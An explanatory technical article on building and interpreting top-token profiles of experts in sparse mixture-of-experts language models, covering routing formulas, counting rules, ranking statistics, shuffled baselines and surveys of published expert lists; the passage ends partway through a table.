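# Top-token profiles of experts in sparse mixture-of-experts language models

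## How a mixture-of-experts layer sends tokens to experts

In a sparse mixture-of-experts language model, a small learned component called the router sends each piece of text through only a few of many small parallel networks, called experts. This design lets a model hold far more parameters (the numbers it learns in training) than it uses on any one piece of text, and it has become the usual choice for large language models. A top-token profile ranks the words and word fragments most strongly associated with one expert. It is the simplest way to look for what that expert has learned.

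*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) dates the mixture-of-experts idea to 1991, when Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed a gating network that weights the outputs of several local experts. All the experts usually ran on every input, so each added expert increased the computation. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues ran only the few highest-scoring experts for each input, which is what "sparse" refers to.

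### Tokens and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. Every token has an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and the entry's number is its token ID. The word "Sunday" has the same token ID in a parish newsletter and in a football report. A fragment such as "icillin", the end of "penicillin", can have its own ID.

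The model turns each token ID into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. In early layers, the hidden state depends mostly on the token ID. In later layers, the token "Sunday" can have quite different hidden states in a passage about hymns and a passage about goals, because attention has mixed in different context.

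In an ordinary (dense) model, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with E smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router uses each token's hidden state to select k of them to process it. Much of the difficulty in reading profiles arises because they count token IDs, while the router selects experts based on hidden states.

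### The router, with numbers

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give the form that covers most recent models. For a token with hidden state h, the router computes

g = P h

where P is a learned table of numbers with one row for each expert. The result g holds one score, or logit, per expert. The router keeps the k experts with the highest logits, a rule known as top-k routing. A further function, usually a softmax or a normalised sigmoid, converts the logits into routing weights, and the layer's output is

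output = sum over the k chosen experts of (routing weight × expert's output)

Experts outside the top k do not run at all.

As an example, a toy layer has four experts, k = 2 and a hidden state of two numbers, h = (2, 1). To get each expert's logit, the layer multiplies that expert's row of P by h, entry by entry, and adds the products. For expert 2, the logit is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. The softmax then raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all four, so that the final values add up to one.

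| Expert | Row of P | Logit | Softmax over all four | Routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 0.03 | not chosen |
| 4 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.0 | 0.09 | not chosen |

The router selects experts 2 and 1, which have the highest scores. Their softmax values add up to 0.88, and dividing each by that sum gives the routing weights 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 2 outputs (1, −1) and expert 1 outputs (2, 3), the layer's output is 0.73 × (1, −1) + 0.27 × (2, 3), or about (1.27, 0.08). The model adds this to the vector it passes to the next layer.

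Some models skip the division by 0.88. The 16-expert models in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) include it, but the formula in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) leaves it out. In the toy layer, leaving it out would shrink the output by 12 percent without changing its direction. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) reports that both variants are common, and that the division stops a token with a flat spread of scores from getting a weak output just because most of the probability fell on experts that never ran. Neither the division nor the choice between softmax and sigmoid affects which experts receive the token, because experts are selected by the rank of their logits and both functions preserve that order.

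Context can change the ranking of experts. If the same token ID appears in another sentence, where attention gives it the hidden state (1, 2), the logits become 0.5, 2.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the router now picks experts 2 and 4. A token ID's share for an expert is the fraction of its occurrences that go to that expert. Over these two occurrences, the share is 100 percent for expert 2, 50 percent each for experts 1 and 4, and 0 percent for expert 3. The shares add up to 200 percent because every token goes to two experts.

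Layers in real models are larger. The table lists a few models, with figures from Li, from Muennighoff and colleagues, and from *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). The last column is the fraction of tokens each expert would receive if the router spread them evenly.

| Model | Developer | Experts per layer (E) | Chosen per token (k) | k/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | 8 | 2 | 25% |
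| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Allen Institute for AI and others | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 128 | 8 | 6.25% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |

A few layers choose experts without learned scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, describes a model whose first several layers use a fixed hash function to assign experts to each token ID. Each expert in these layers receives either 0 or 100 percent of a token's occurrences, so its profile would reflect the hash function rather than anything the model learned.

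### Expert numbers and shared experts

An expert's number is only the number of its row in P. Reordering the rows and the experts in the same way leaves the model unchanged. ElKady and colleagues point out that experts develop whatever roles they have during training, rather than being predefined modules such as "the code expert".

Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 3 in layer 7 has no special connection with expert 3 in layer 8. A profile therefore describes one expert in one layer of one model. OLMoE-1B-7B has 16 layers of 64 experts, which makes 1,024 experts to profile, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128, which makes 6,144.

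Some models add shared experts, which process every token alongside the experts the router picks. Shared experts are meant to capture common features and leave specialised ones to the routed experts, according to *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Cohere's Command A+ has one shared expert and 128 routed ones, according to *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), and DeepSeek-V4 also uses shared experts. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a model with 32 routed experts, four of them active, to one with 31 routed experts, three of them active, plus one shared expert. The version with the shared expert did slightly worse, and they left it out of OLMoE. A shared expert has no informative top-token profile because its share is 100 percent for every token ID.

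### Why training spreads the tokens out

Without a mechanism to spread tokens across experts, a router tends to send nearly all of them to a few experts. An expert that does well early receives more tokens, learns more from them and scores higher still, while the others get too little training to catch up. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without such a mechanism, the router in the first layer initially sent all tokens to a single expert. It later began to use a second, but the remaining experts were "dead weights" that took up memory. Uneven routing also wastes hardware, because the experts often sit on different chips and one overloaded expert can delay the whole layer.

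Load balancing discourages the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. The common method adds a penalty to the training loss. For each expert, the fraction of tokens it received is multiplied by the average probability the router gave it, and the penalty is the sum of these products times the number of experts. With four experts and k = 1, the penalty is 1 for a perfectly even router and 4 for a router that sends every token to the same expert with probability 1. OLMoE's developers gave this penalty a weight of 0.01.

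DeepSeek-V4 mainly uses another method, which Li describes. Training adds a bias to each expert's score, raising the bias for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones. The bias affects which experts are selected but not the routing weights. Under either method, some tokens go to an expert that was not their best match. In the toy layer, a large enough negative bias on expert 1 would cause the router to select expert 4 instead, whatever the token was. A profile can therefore contain tokens that were sent to an expert partly because it was underused.

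### What a profile shows

A top-token profile ranks the token IDs most strongly associated with one expert in one layer. Ranking by share is one way to do it, and Muennighoff and colleagues did so for OLMoE, using web text and counting only the highest-scoring expert for each token. These are some of the entries they print for expert 3 in layer 7:

| Token | Share |
|---|---|
| brother | 91% |
| Daisy | 83% |
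| daughter | 78% |
| mum | 75% |
| father | 72% |
| wife | 70% |
| husband | 70% |
| boy | 61% |

This expert had the highest score of the 64 experts for 91% of the occurrences of "brother" in the sample. The obvious label for it is "family".

People use top-token profiles to work out which tokens reach an expert, why they reach it, and what the expert does with them. A profile measures only which tokens reach the expert. The rest has to be inferred, and researchers disagree about how much can be inferred. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some studies treat specialisation as a defining property of these models, while others doubt that routing preferences alone are reliable evidence of what an expert is for.

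The router may send family words to expert 3 for any of three reasons, each of which predicts much the same list of top tokens. It may be responding to kinship terms, or to nouns for people in general, which would account for "boy". Or it may be responding to narrative prose, where all these words are common and a name like Daisy would fit; Muennighoff and colleagues report that expert 3 is among the three most active experts in its layer on text from books.

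Wang and colleagues argue that because the router's map P is linear, tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores, so explaining the routing requires explaining what the hidden states represent. But tokens with very different hidden states can still go to the same expert, so two neighbouring tokens in a profile need not have anything in common in the model's representations.

For that reason, some researchers try to explain routing with sparse autoencoder features instead of tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original. Each position in the list is a feature, which corresponds to a direction in the hidden state and, ideally, is active for one pattern that a person can describe. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) trained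 sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features on OLMoE, with 32 features active for any given token.

A unit, which can be a neuron, a feature or a whole expert, is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. It matters which kind of unit a claim is about, because an expert could respond to many concepts even if each neuron inside it responded to only one.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. Lasy and colleagues give the example of an expert that is active both for preprocessor directives in C and C++ and for herbs and spices. Many cases are less clear, such as expert 37 in OLMoE's layer 7, whose top tokens include "Sunday", "Thursday", "Christmas", "Olympic", "rugby" and "Championship". Those could be two concepts, the calendar and sport, or one, scheduled events, and the list isn't enough to tell which.

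A profile doesn't record what an expert does with its tokens. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that an expert's output may be close to zero even when the router selects it. They measure an expert's contribution as its routing weight times the length of its output vector. In the toy layer, the router gave expert 2 almost three times the weight of expert 1, but their contributions were nearly equal, at 1.03 and 0.97 respectively.

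An expert's effect depends on both the size and the direction of the change it makes. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert in OLMoE's last layer that is active inside formatting commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. This expert makes closing brackets more likely as the next token, but a list of the tokens sent to it might contain none.

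## Recording the routing and ranking the tokens for each expert

Building a top-token profile starts with choosing a corpus (a body of text) and running the model over it once, while logging which experts the router picks for each token in each layer. The next steps are to count how often each token ID goes to each expert, rank the token IDs from those counts, drop those with too few occurrences, and compare the ranking with what chance would produce. Most of these steps involve choices that can completely change the profile. For example, changing only the ranking formula can change an expert's top token from "the" to "Therefore" or "Quran".

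### Choosing the text

A token can enter a profile only if it occurs in the corpus often enough to measure, and most tokens in a vocabulary are rare in any sample. For example, an expert that mostly handles Finnish may look unspecialised, or specialised in something else, if the corpus is English news.

Researchers usually choose large, general text collections. Muennighoff and colleagues used a random 0.5% of the validation set of C4, a crawl of the web. *Self-Routing* (2026) tests a router that takes its scores directly from entries of the hidden state instead of learning the table P. The paper used about 4.5 million tokens of OpenWebText, another web collection. Lasy and colleagues used the Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal documents and code as well as web text.

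A broad corpus covers more of what an expert might do, but the results also depend on the corpus's mix of text, such as code and prose. Suppose an expert receives 90% of the occurrences of "return" in code and 10% of those in prose. If half the occurrences in the corpus come from code, the expert receives 50% of them overall. If only a tenth come from code, the same expert receives 18%.

The length of each passage also matters. To collect examples for labelling experts, Herbst and colleagues took one random 32-token excerpt from each document in a version of the Pile until they had two million tokens. This spread the sample over 62,500 documents, so no single document could dominate it. However, each token in an excerpt has at most 31 tokens before it, so in later layers the router may send it to different experts than it would in the full document.

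The text can also be the model's own output. Wang and colleagues found that routing on a prompt does not predict routing on the text the model then generates, so a profile built from one may not hold for the other.

### Running the model and keeping the log

For each token and layer, the log needs to include the token ID, the IDs of the chosen experts and their routing weights. Running a million tokens through OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 16 layers and uses eight experts per token in each, produces 128 million expert choices. The program can add each choice to the count table as it goes instead of storing them all, but keeping the log makes it possible to try another ranking later without running the model again.

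The log should hold the experts the layer actually used. Working out the top k afterwards from the router's scores alone gives wrong results for models such as DeepSeek-V4, which add a load-balancing bias to the scores before selecting experts. "The top expert" is also ambiguous in such a model, because the expert with the highest biased score may not have the largest weight.

Padding tokens don't belong in the counts. Programs process passages in batches and fill out the shorter ones with these tokens, which carry no text. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained small models with up to 256 experts per layer and found that padding made up about 24% of their batches. They report that padding contaminates the routing statistics unless the program masks it out.

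The first token of each passage is another candidate for removal. Wang and colleagues compared the hidden states of pairs of tokens in five models and found that the first token was an extreme outlier, whatever the passage. Its routing probably depends more on its position than on its token ID. The first token makes up only 0.05% of a 2,000-token document, but about 3% of a 32-token excerpt.

### What to add to the table for each token

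The simplest rule adds 1 to the table for the token's highest-scoring expert and ignores the others. Another adds 1 for each of the k chosen experts. A program can also add the routing weight, or the routing weight times the length (the norm) of the expert's output vector. In the toy layer from the previous section, where the router sent a token to experts 1 and 2, these rules give quite different pictures of the same event:

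| Rule | Added for expert 1 | Added for expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top expert only | 0 | 1 |
| All k chosen experts | 1 | 1 |
| Routing weight | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Routing weight × output norm | 0.97 | 1.03 |

Counting only each token's top expert gives the sharpest contrasts. If OLMoE used its 64 experts evenly, each would be the top choice for 1.6% of tokens and among the eight chosen for 12.5%. A share of 50% is therefore 32 times the average in a top-1 profile, but 4 times in a profile that counts all eight. Top-1 shares are also easy to read because each token ID's shares add up to 100% across all the experts.

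A top-1 profile leaves out seven of the eight experts that process each token in OLMoE, and some experts are seldom or never ranked first. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained one of their models with two and later four experts active for each token. Every expert was in use when the router chose four, but when they evaluated the model with only the top expert active, some experts received no tokens and so would have blank top-1 profiles.

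Muennighoff and colleagues also found that OLMoE's top expert for a token took longer to settle during training than the full set of eight. After 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the top-eight choices already matched those of the finished model. Profiles from two checkpoints (saved versions) of one model may therefore differ more when only the top expert is counted. For most purposes, it makes sense to count all k experts and add a top-1 profile as a check.

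Routing weights are a compromise between the two. A barely chosen expert gets a little credit, and there is no sharp line between first and second place. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) goes further in this direction and sums the router's probabilities instead of counting choices. The fraction of routing that belongs to expert e is then

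p(e) = sum of e's probabilities over all tokens / sum of all experts' probabilities over all tokens

Limiting the upper sum to tokens in one linguistic category gives the joint probability of that expert and that category. The same formula works with token IDs in place of categories.

None of these three rules uses the expert's output. Herbst and colleagues' measure multiplies the routing weight by the output norm, and it is the best-motivated rule for finding the tokens for which the expert changes the model's computation most. However, it takes more work because the program has to read each expert's output inside the layer, and a few tokens with very large outputs can dominate the sums.

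Lasy and colleagues provide some evidence on whether using the norm is worth the extra work. They had a language model describe each expert in gpt-oss-20b from passages in which the expert was active, then tested how well another model could use the description to predict when the expert would be active. They scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of predicted cases that were right) with recall (the share of real cases that were found). Mean F1 was 0.417 when passages were ranked by routing weight and 0.383 when they were ranked by weight times norm. The ranking method may not fully explain this difference, because the prompts for the norm-based descriptions also listed tokens that the expert promotes. The test also measured how well the descriptions predicted routing, which should favor routing weights. The result gives no reason to prefer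 the norm for a profile of which tokens reach an expert, though the norm could still be better for studying an expert's effects.

### Input token or next token

Each count must also be recorded under a token ID. Muennighoff and colleagues define three versions of the profile, using the input token, the true next token in the text, or the next token that the model predicts. The input token is the obvious choice because the router reads its hidden state. They also use the next token because a language model predicts it at each position, and the hidden state gradually comes to hold information about that prediction.

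The input token is the natural choice for early layers, where the hidden state still depends mostly on it. The true next token needs no extra recording because it is the next entry in the log. However, the router has no access to it, so any association must come through what the model has computed from the earlier text. Using the predicted token requires running the model to its final output and recording the most likely next token, but it captures the model's prediction even when the actual text differs. Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in OLMoE's later layers follows the predicted token more closely than the input token.

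An expert's apparent subject can depend on whether the ranking uses input tokens or predicted tokens. For expert 3 in OLMoE's layer 7, the top input tokens are family words such as "brother", at 91%. The top predicted tokens are "hood" at 36% and "mother" at 35%, with "married", "died" and "taught" further down. These shares are much lower, and the words would fit a label about life stories as well as one about families. Both lists are useful because an expert with miscellaneous-looking input tokens may have very uniform predictions, as does the bracket-closing expert that Herbst and colleagues describe.

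The same word can also have several token IDs that look identical in a printed list. Another expert in the same layer has "God" in its list twice, at 90% and at 77%. These must be two vocabulary entries, most likely one with a space in front and one without. The program should count them separately, since the model treats them as different tokens, and print the space as a visible mark.

### The count table and the ranking formulas

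The result for each layer is a table with a row for every token ID and a column for every expert. With 50,000 token IDs and 64 experts, it has 3.2 million cells, most of them holding zero or a very small number. All the usual rankings need only four quantities from it:

- N(x, E), the number of times token ID x went to expert E
- N(x), the number of times x occurred
- N(E), the number of tokens that went to E
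- N, the number of tokens in the sample

**Raw count** ranks token IDs by N(x, E), which shows what the expert processes most and is useful for questions about its workload. *Self-Routing* lists the 20 token IDs that each expert receives most often. Lasy and colleagues use raw counts in a simple baseline called Unigram Lookup, which stores the 100 most frequent token IDs for each expert and predicts that the expert will be active whenever one of them appears. The weakness of raw count is that it favours tokens that are common in the text overall. If the router ignored token IDs, every expert in the layer would have nearly the same list, made up of commas, full stops and words like "the".

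**Share** corrects for how common a token is:

share(x, E) = N(x, E) / N(x)

Muennighoff and colleagues call this vocabulary specialisation. They mark the count in the numerator with a superscript k, the number of top experts it includes, so a token's share for k = 8 is at least as high as its share for k = 1.

**Lift** compares the share with the expert's overall traffic:

lift(x, E) = share(x, E) / (N(E) / N)

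A lift of 1 means the expert receives x at the same rate as it receives tokens in general, and a lift of 6 means it receives x at six times that rate.

**Pointwise mutual information** (PMI) is a measure of association from information theory. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(x, E) = log₂ [ p(x, E) / (p(x) × p(E)) ]

With one expert per token, p(x, E) is N(x, E)/N, p(x) is N(x)/N and p(E) is N(E)/N. Substituting these and cancelling gives the logarithm of N(x, E) × N / (N(x) × N(E)), the logarithm of the lift. If the table counts k experts per token, p(x, E) and p(E) are both divided by k, which cancels.

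Share, lift and PMI rank the tokens identically within one expert, so choosing among them changes only the numbers printed beside the tokens in that expert's profile. Lift is each token's share divided by the same positive number, N(E)/N, and PMI is the logarithm of lift. Neither step changes the order, because dividing by a positive constant keeps larger numbers larger, and a larger number has a larger logarithm.

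Share alone can make two experts look equally specialised even when their lifts differ widely. In the *Self-Routing* experiments, the busiest expert in a layer received 45.3% of tokens on average under an ordinary learned router. For an expert with that much traffic, a token with a share of 90% has a lift of only about 2. For an expert that receives 1 token in 64, the same share gives a lift of about 58. Muennighoff and colleagues account for traffic in their domain charts by drawing a line at 12.5%, the rate for an evenly used expert, but lift is more exact because it uses each expert's actual traffic.

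Lift can also be calculated from the tokens an expert receives. Lasy and colleagues divide the fraction of an expert's tokens that come from a given part of the Pile by that part's fraction of the corpus. This equals the fraction of that part's tokens that go to the expert, divided by the expert's fraction of all tokens, so it is lift for a domain instead of a token ID.

**A lower confidence bound** on the share corrects for small samples. A token that went to an expert 5 times out of 5 has a share of 100%, but five occurrences can't establish that the true share is near 100%. The bound is a cautious estimate of how low the true share could reasonably be. With p for the observed share and n for N(x), the Wilson lower bound is

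[ p + z²/(2n) − z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Wilson formula suits this job better than the textbook margin of error, z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero whenever p is 100% and so would treat 5 out of 5 as a certainty.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical layer with eight experts and top-1 routing, expert 3 receives 125,000 of one million sampled tokens, or 12.5%, the same share it would get under even routing. These include 6,000 of the 50,000 occurrences of "the", 300 of the 400 occurrences of "Therefore", and all five occurrences of "Quran".

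| Token | N(x, E) | N(x) | Share | Lift | PMI (bits) | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6,000 | 50,000 | 12% | 0.96 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Therefore | 300 | 400 | 75% | 6.0 | 2.58 | 0.71 |
| Quran | 5 | 5 | 100% | 8.0 | 3.00 | 0.57 |

"The" has the highest raw count by a wide margin. But its lift is 0.96, so the expert receives slightly less of "the" than it would if routing did not depend on the token. A label based on the raw count would reflect how common the word is in English rather than anything specific to the expert.

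"Quran" ranks first by share, lift and PMI. Its lift of 8 is the highest possible for this expert, because a share can't exceed 100% and 1 divided by 0.125 is 8. Any token ID that occurred just once and went to expert 3 would tie with it.

"Therefore" ranks first by the Wilson bound. Its p is 0.75 and its n is 400, so z²/(2n) is 0.0048 and the square-root term is 0.0427. The numerator is 0.75 + 0.0048 − 0.0427 = 0.7121, and dividing by 1.0096 gives 0.705. When p is 1, the formula simplifies to n/(n + z²), which for "Quran" is 5/8.84, or 0.57. So the true share of "Therefore" is unlikely to be much below 71%, while the data for "Quran" are compatible with a true share as low as 57%. If "Quran" had occurred ten times and gone to expert 3 every time, its bound would be 0.72 and it would return to first place.

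For most profiles, the lower bound is the best of these rankings, with the share and the number of occurrences printed beside each token. Like share and lift, however, it can produce a list that looks coherent but covers almost none of the tokens the expert processes. For example, "Therefore" and "Quran" together account for 305 of the 125,000 tokens that expert 3 processes, or about 0.2%. Adding up N(x, E) for the listed tokens and dividing by N(E) gives the fraction of the expert's tokens that the list covers.

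### Rare tokens and how many to list

Muennighoff and colleagues exclude token IDs with fewer than 10 appearances instead of using a confidence bound. This cutoff is easier to explain, and a simple calculation supports a number of about that size. Suppose the router in the eight-expert layer ignored token IDs and used all the experts evenly. Two occurrences of a token ID would both go to the same expert one time in 8, and five would do so one time in 4,096. If a sample contained 20,000 token IDs with five occurrences each, about five of them would reach a share of 100% by chance. With ten occurrences, the probability that all of them go to the same expert is one in 134 million.

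A hard cutoff of 10 occurrences discards a token that appears 9 times and treats one that appears 10 times the same as one that appears 10,000 times. With only 10 occurrences, a token's share can only be a multiple of 10%. A sensible procedure drops tokens with fewer than about 10 occurrences to reduce noise, then ranks the rest by the lower bound on their share.

Both methods assume that occurrences are independent, but in real text they often aren't. All five occurrences of "Quran" may come from a single article, in which case they are closer to one observation than to five. The same could be true of 50 occurrences of a character's name in one novel. Also requiring each token to come from a minimum number of different documents removes most of these cases. Taking a single short excerpt from each document, as Herbst and colleagues do, helps too.

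The length of the list affects how coherent it looks. Ternovtsii and Bilak ranked tokens by PMI and used three language models as judges to score how well each expert's tokens belonged together. With 10 tokens per expert, all three judges gave slightly higher scores to the models whose router compares tokens with a learned reference vector for each expert, but the difference was negligible. With 50 tokens per expert, on two other training runs, the judges' scores no longer favored the same kind of router. Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that very common words had diluted the longer lists despite the PMI ranking.

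Published profiles differ on nearly all of these points:

| Source | Text | Ranking | Tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | C4 | Share, at least 10 occurrences | Varies |
| *Self-Routing* | OpenWebText | Raw count | 20 |
| Lasy and colleagues | The Pile | Raw count | 100 |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | PMI | 10 or 50 |

If one study finds mostly punctuation and another finds mostly place names, much of the difference could come from how the tokens were ranked.

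### Comparing the profile with shuffled routing

Ranking an expert's tokens produces top entries even if the routing is random. Shuffling the log shows how strong those entries would look by chance. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) does this by randomly permuting the expert assignments within each layer, so each expert keeps the same number of tokens but gets a random set of them. Building profiles from the shuffled log with the same method and filters gives a baseline that accounts for uneven use of the experts and for the many thousands of token IDs that could rank near the top by chance.

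If the highest lower bound in an expert's shuffled profile is 0.25, then an entry at 0.71 in the real profile is not due to chance. Repeating the shuffle a hundred times shows how much the baseline varies.

Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the sentences and documents they came from, so the test underestimates the associations that chance can produce. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* runs its permutation test on whole sentences, with a threshold of p < 0.01, to test whether routing is associated with linguistic categories. The nearest equivalent for a token profile is to resample whole documents and check whether the same tokens stay at the top.

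Almost any trained router would beat the shuffled baseline, because its scores come from hidden states that start from token IDs. Beating the baseline therefore shows only that routing is associated with token IDs in some way. The baseline is most useful for checking individual entries, to decide how far down the list to trust.

### Summary measures for a whole expert

A single number for each expert makes it possible to compare hundreds of them, or to find the few worth reading in detail. One such number is the entropy of the expert's token distribution, often called vocabulary entropy. If p(x) is now the fraction of the expert's tokens that have ID x, then

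entropy = − sum over x of p(x) × log₂ p(x)

An expert that received only one token ID has an entropy of 0, and one whose tokens were split evenly over 32 IDs has an entropy of 5 bits, since 2⁵ is 32. Dividing the entropy by its highest possible value gives a number between 0 and 1, where lower values mean a more concentrated vocabulary. Ternovtsii and Bilak report averages of 0.330 for one of their models and 0.366 for a matched model with a standard router.

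They also compared entropy with the three language models' coherence scores. Experts with lower entropy tended to have lists with higher scores, but the correlations were between −0.13 and −0.35, so entropy explained at most 12% of the variation in scores and can't replace reading the lists.

An expert's entropy doesn't account for the mix of tokens its layer receives. Suppose that 90% of an expert's tokens are function words and 10% are nouns. Its entropy over these two groups is 0.47 bits, out of a maximum of 1. The expert is clearly selective if the layer as a whole receives half function words and half nouns, but ordinary if the layer also receives 90% function words. Its entropy is the same in both cases. Entropy also tends to be too low for experts with little data. For example, 30 tokens can't have an entropy above 4.9 bits, however varied they are.

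Herbst and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring how far an expert's distribution is from the layer's base rate. They first group the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, using the vectors that the model uses to score next tokens. They repeat the analysis with 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. The clusters are very broad at 10, but narrow enough at 5,000 that one consists of words like "bee", "bees" and "honey". For each expert, they calculate P, the fraction of its tokens in each cluster. The base rate, Q, is the average of P over the experts in the layer.

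The distance they use is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares both distributions with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ × sum of P log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the clusters. The result is 0 if the expert's mix is the same as the layer's and 1 if the two have no cluster in common. In the example with two groups, P is (0.9, 0.1), Q is (0.5, 0.5) and M is (0.7, 0.3). The first sum is 0.168, the second is 0.126, and the divergence is their average, 0.147. If Q were also (0.9, 0.1), the divergence would be 0.

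Small samples push the divergence up, because a handful of tokens never matches the base rate exactly. To correct for this, Herbst and colleagues draw n tokens at random from the base rate Q, where n is the number of tokens the expert received, and calculate the sample's divergence from Q. They repeat this and average the results to estimate the score an unspecialised expert with n tokens would get, then subtract that average from the expert's score.

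The correction can be large. If there were 5,000 equally common clusters, a random expert with 5,000 tokens would score about 0.24. One with 125,000 tokens, the average for OLMoE when each of a million tokens goes to eight experts, would score about 0.007. Without the subtraction, the least used experts in a layer would tend to appear the most specialized.

The base rate Q is a plain average over experts, so in a model with uneven routing, an expert with 1,000 tokens influences Q as much as an expert with 100,000. If the little-used experts receive unusual tokens, Q will differ from the mix of tokens in the text, and an expert that received a representative sample of the text would still get a score above zero. Weighting each expert by its number of tokens would fix this.

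Herbst and colleagues apply the same formula to the tokens that an expert's output makes more likely, which gives a separate score for what the expert does. The two scores can differ widely for the same expert, and they are relevant to whether experts are single-purpose specialists.

The corresponding measure for a whole layer is the mutual information between token IDs and experts. It is the average PMI over the token–expert pairs in the log, and it measures how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the expert. Ternovtsii and Bilak normalise it to lie between 0 and 1 and get 0.515 and 0.512 for their two kinds of router. Mutual information is also above zero for random routing in a finite sample. To correct for this, *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* subtracts the value from shuffled assignments. The paper measures how well groups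 of related tokens predict the top expert. The corrected scores for its four kinds of model range from 0.0006, hardly better than shuffled routing, to 0.1428.

### What a published profile must report

Someone who wants to check or reuse a profile needs the following:

- the model and checkpoint, the layer and expert numbers, and whether the layers count from 0 or 1
- the corpus, the number of tokens and documents, the length of the passages, and whether people or the model wrote the text
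- the positions left out, such as padding and first tokens
- whether the counts cover the top expert or all k, and whether they use routing weights or output norms
- whether the token IDs are input tokens, true next tokens or predicted next tokens
- the ranking formula and the minimum number of occurrences
- for each listed token, its share, its number of occurrences and the number of documents it came from
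- the fraction of all tokens that the expert receives, and the fraction of the expert's tokens that the list covers
- the top scores from shuffled routing

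## What the top tokens share: word class, punctuation, formatting and language

In most published profiles, an expert's top tokens share a form or a grammatical role. One expert gets commas and line breaks, another gets auxiliary verbs, and another gets numbers or pieces of surnames. Some lists have an obvious topic, like the family words in OLMoE's layer 7, but those lists come from a ranking that places common tokens lower. Other experts seem to divide text by language, although the cause may be the script or how the tokenizer splits text.

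### Early lists

The oldest lists come from an English-to-French translation model that Shazeer and colleagues (2017) trained for *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. Its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, had 2,048 experts. For three of these experts, they sorted the inputs in a training batch by routing weight and printed the top ones with the words around them. The top inputs for expert 381 were "researchers", "innovation" and similar words. Those for expert 2004 included words about speed, such as "rapidly", "swift" and "quick", but also "static" and "volatile".

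In every printed context for expert 752, the word was "a", and it came after verbs such as "plays" or "taken" and before words such as "leading", "central" or "critical". These contexts suggest a much narrower pattern than the indefinite article in general. A top-token profile would miss this because it would list only "a", and the obvious label would be "indefinite article".

Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, trained an English model with a single mixture-of-experts layer halfway up the stack. It had 128 experts and sent each token to one of them. They printed the five most frequent tokens for 21 of the experts, including these:

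| Expert | Most frequent tokens |
|---|---|
| 5 | year, years, billion, million, tonnes |
| 42 | two, 50, 1, 80, 000 |
| 72 | is, was, be, been, were |
| 101 | B, T, W, H, k |
| 125 | his, 's, its, their, our |

The "previous words" in the caption are most likely the current input tokens, which are "previous" to the word the model is about to predict. According to the text, the token the model reads at a given step often indicates the expert at that same step.

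Lewis and colleagues suggest that the tokens in each list tend to have similar next tokens. For example, a noun or an adjective usually follows "his", "its" and "their". Expert 125's list would therefore be the same whether the expert responds to possessives or to positions where a noun phrase is about to continue. The 21 experts are a selection, and Lewis and colleagues say that for many of the others, the choice of expert depends on longer context and is harder to display.

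Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, studied a model with an encoder and a decoder, each with six mixture-of-experts layers of 32 experts. In training, the encoder reads text with some spans cut out, and the decoder writes the missing words. Numbered placeholders called sentinel tokens mark the gaps. The researchers passed a batch of text through the model and read the assignments by hand, without a ranking formula. These are some of the encoder experts they found in the version trained on English text from C4:

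| Speciality | Layer | Some of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 2, 6 | commas |
| Conjunctions and articles | 3, 6 | the, and |
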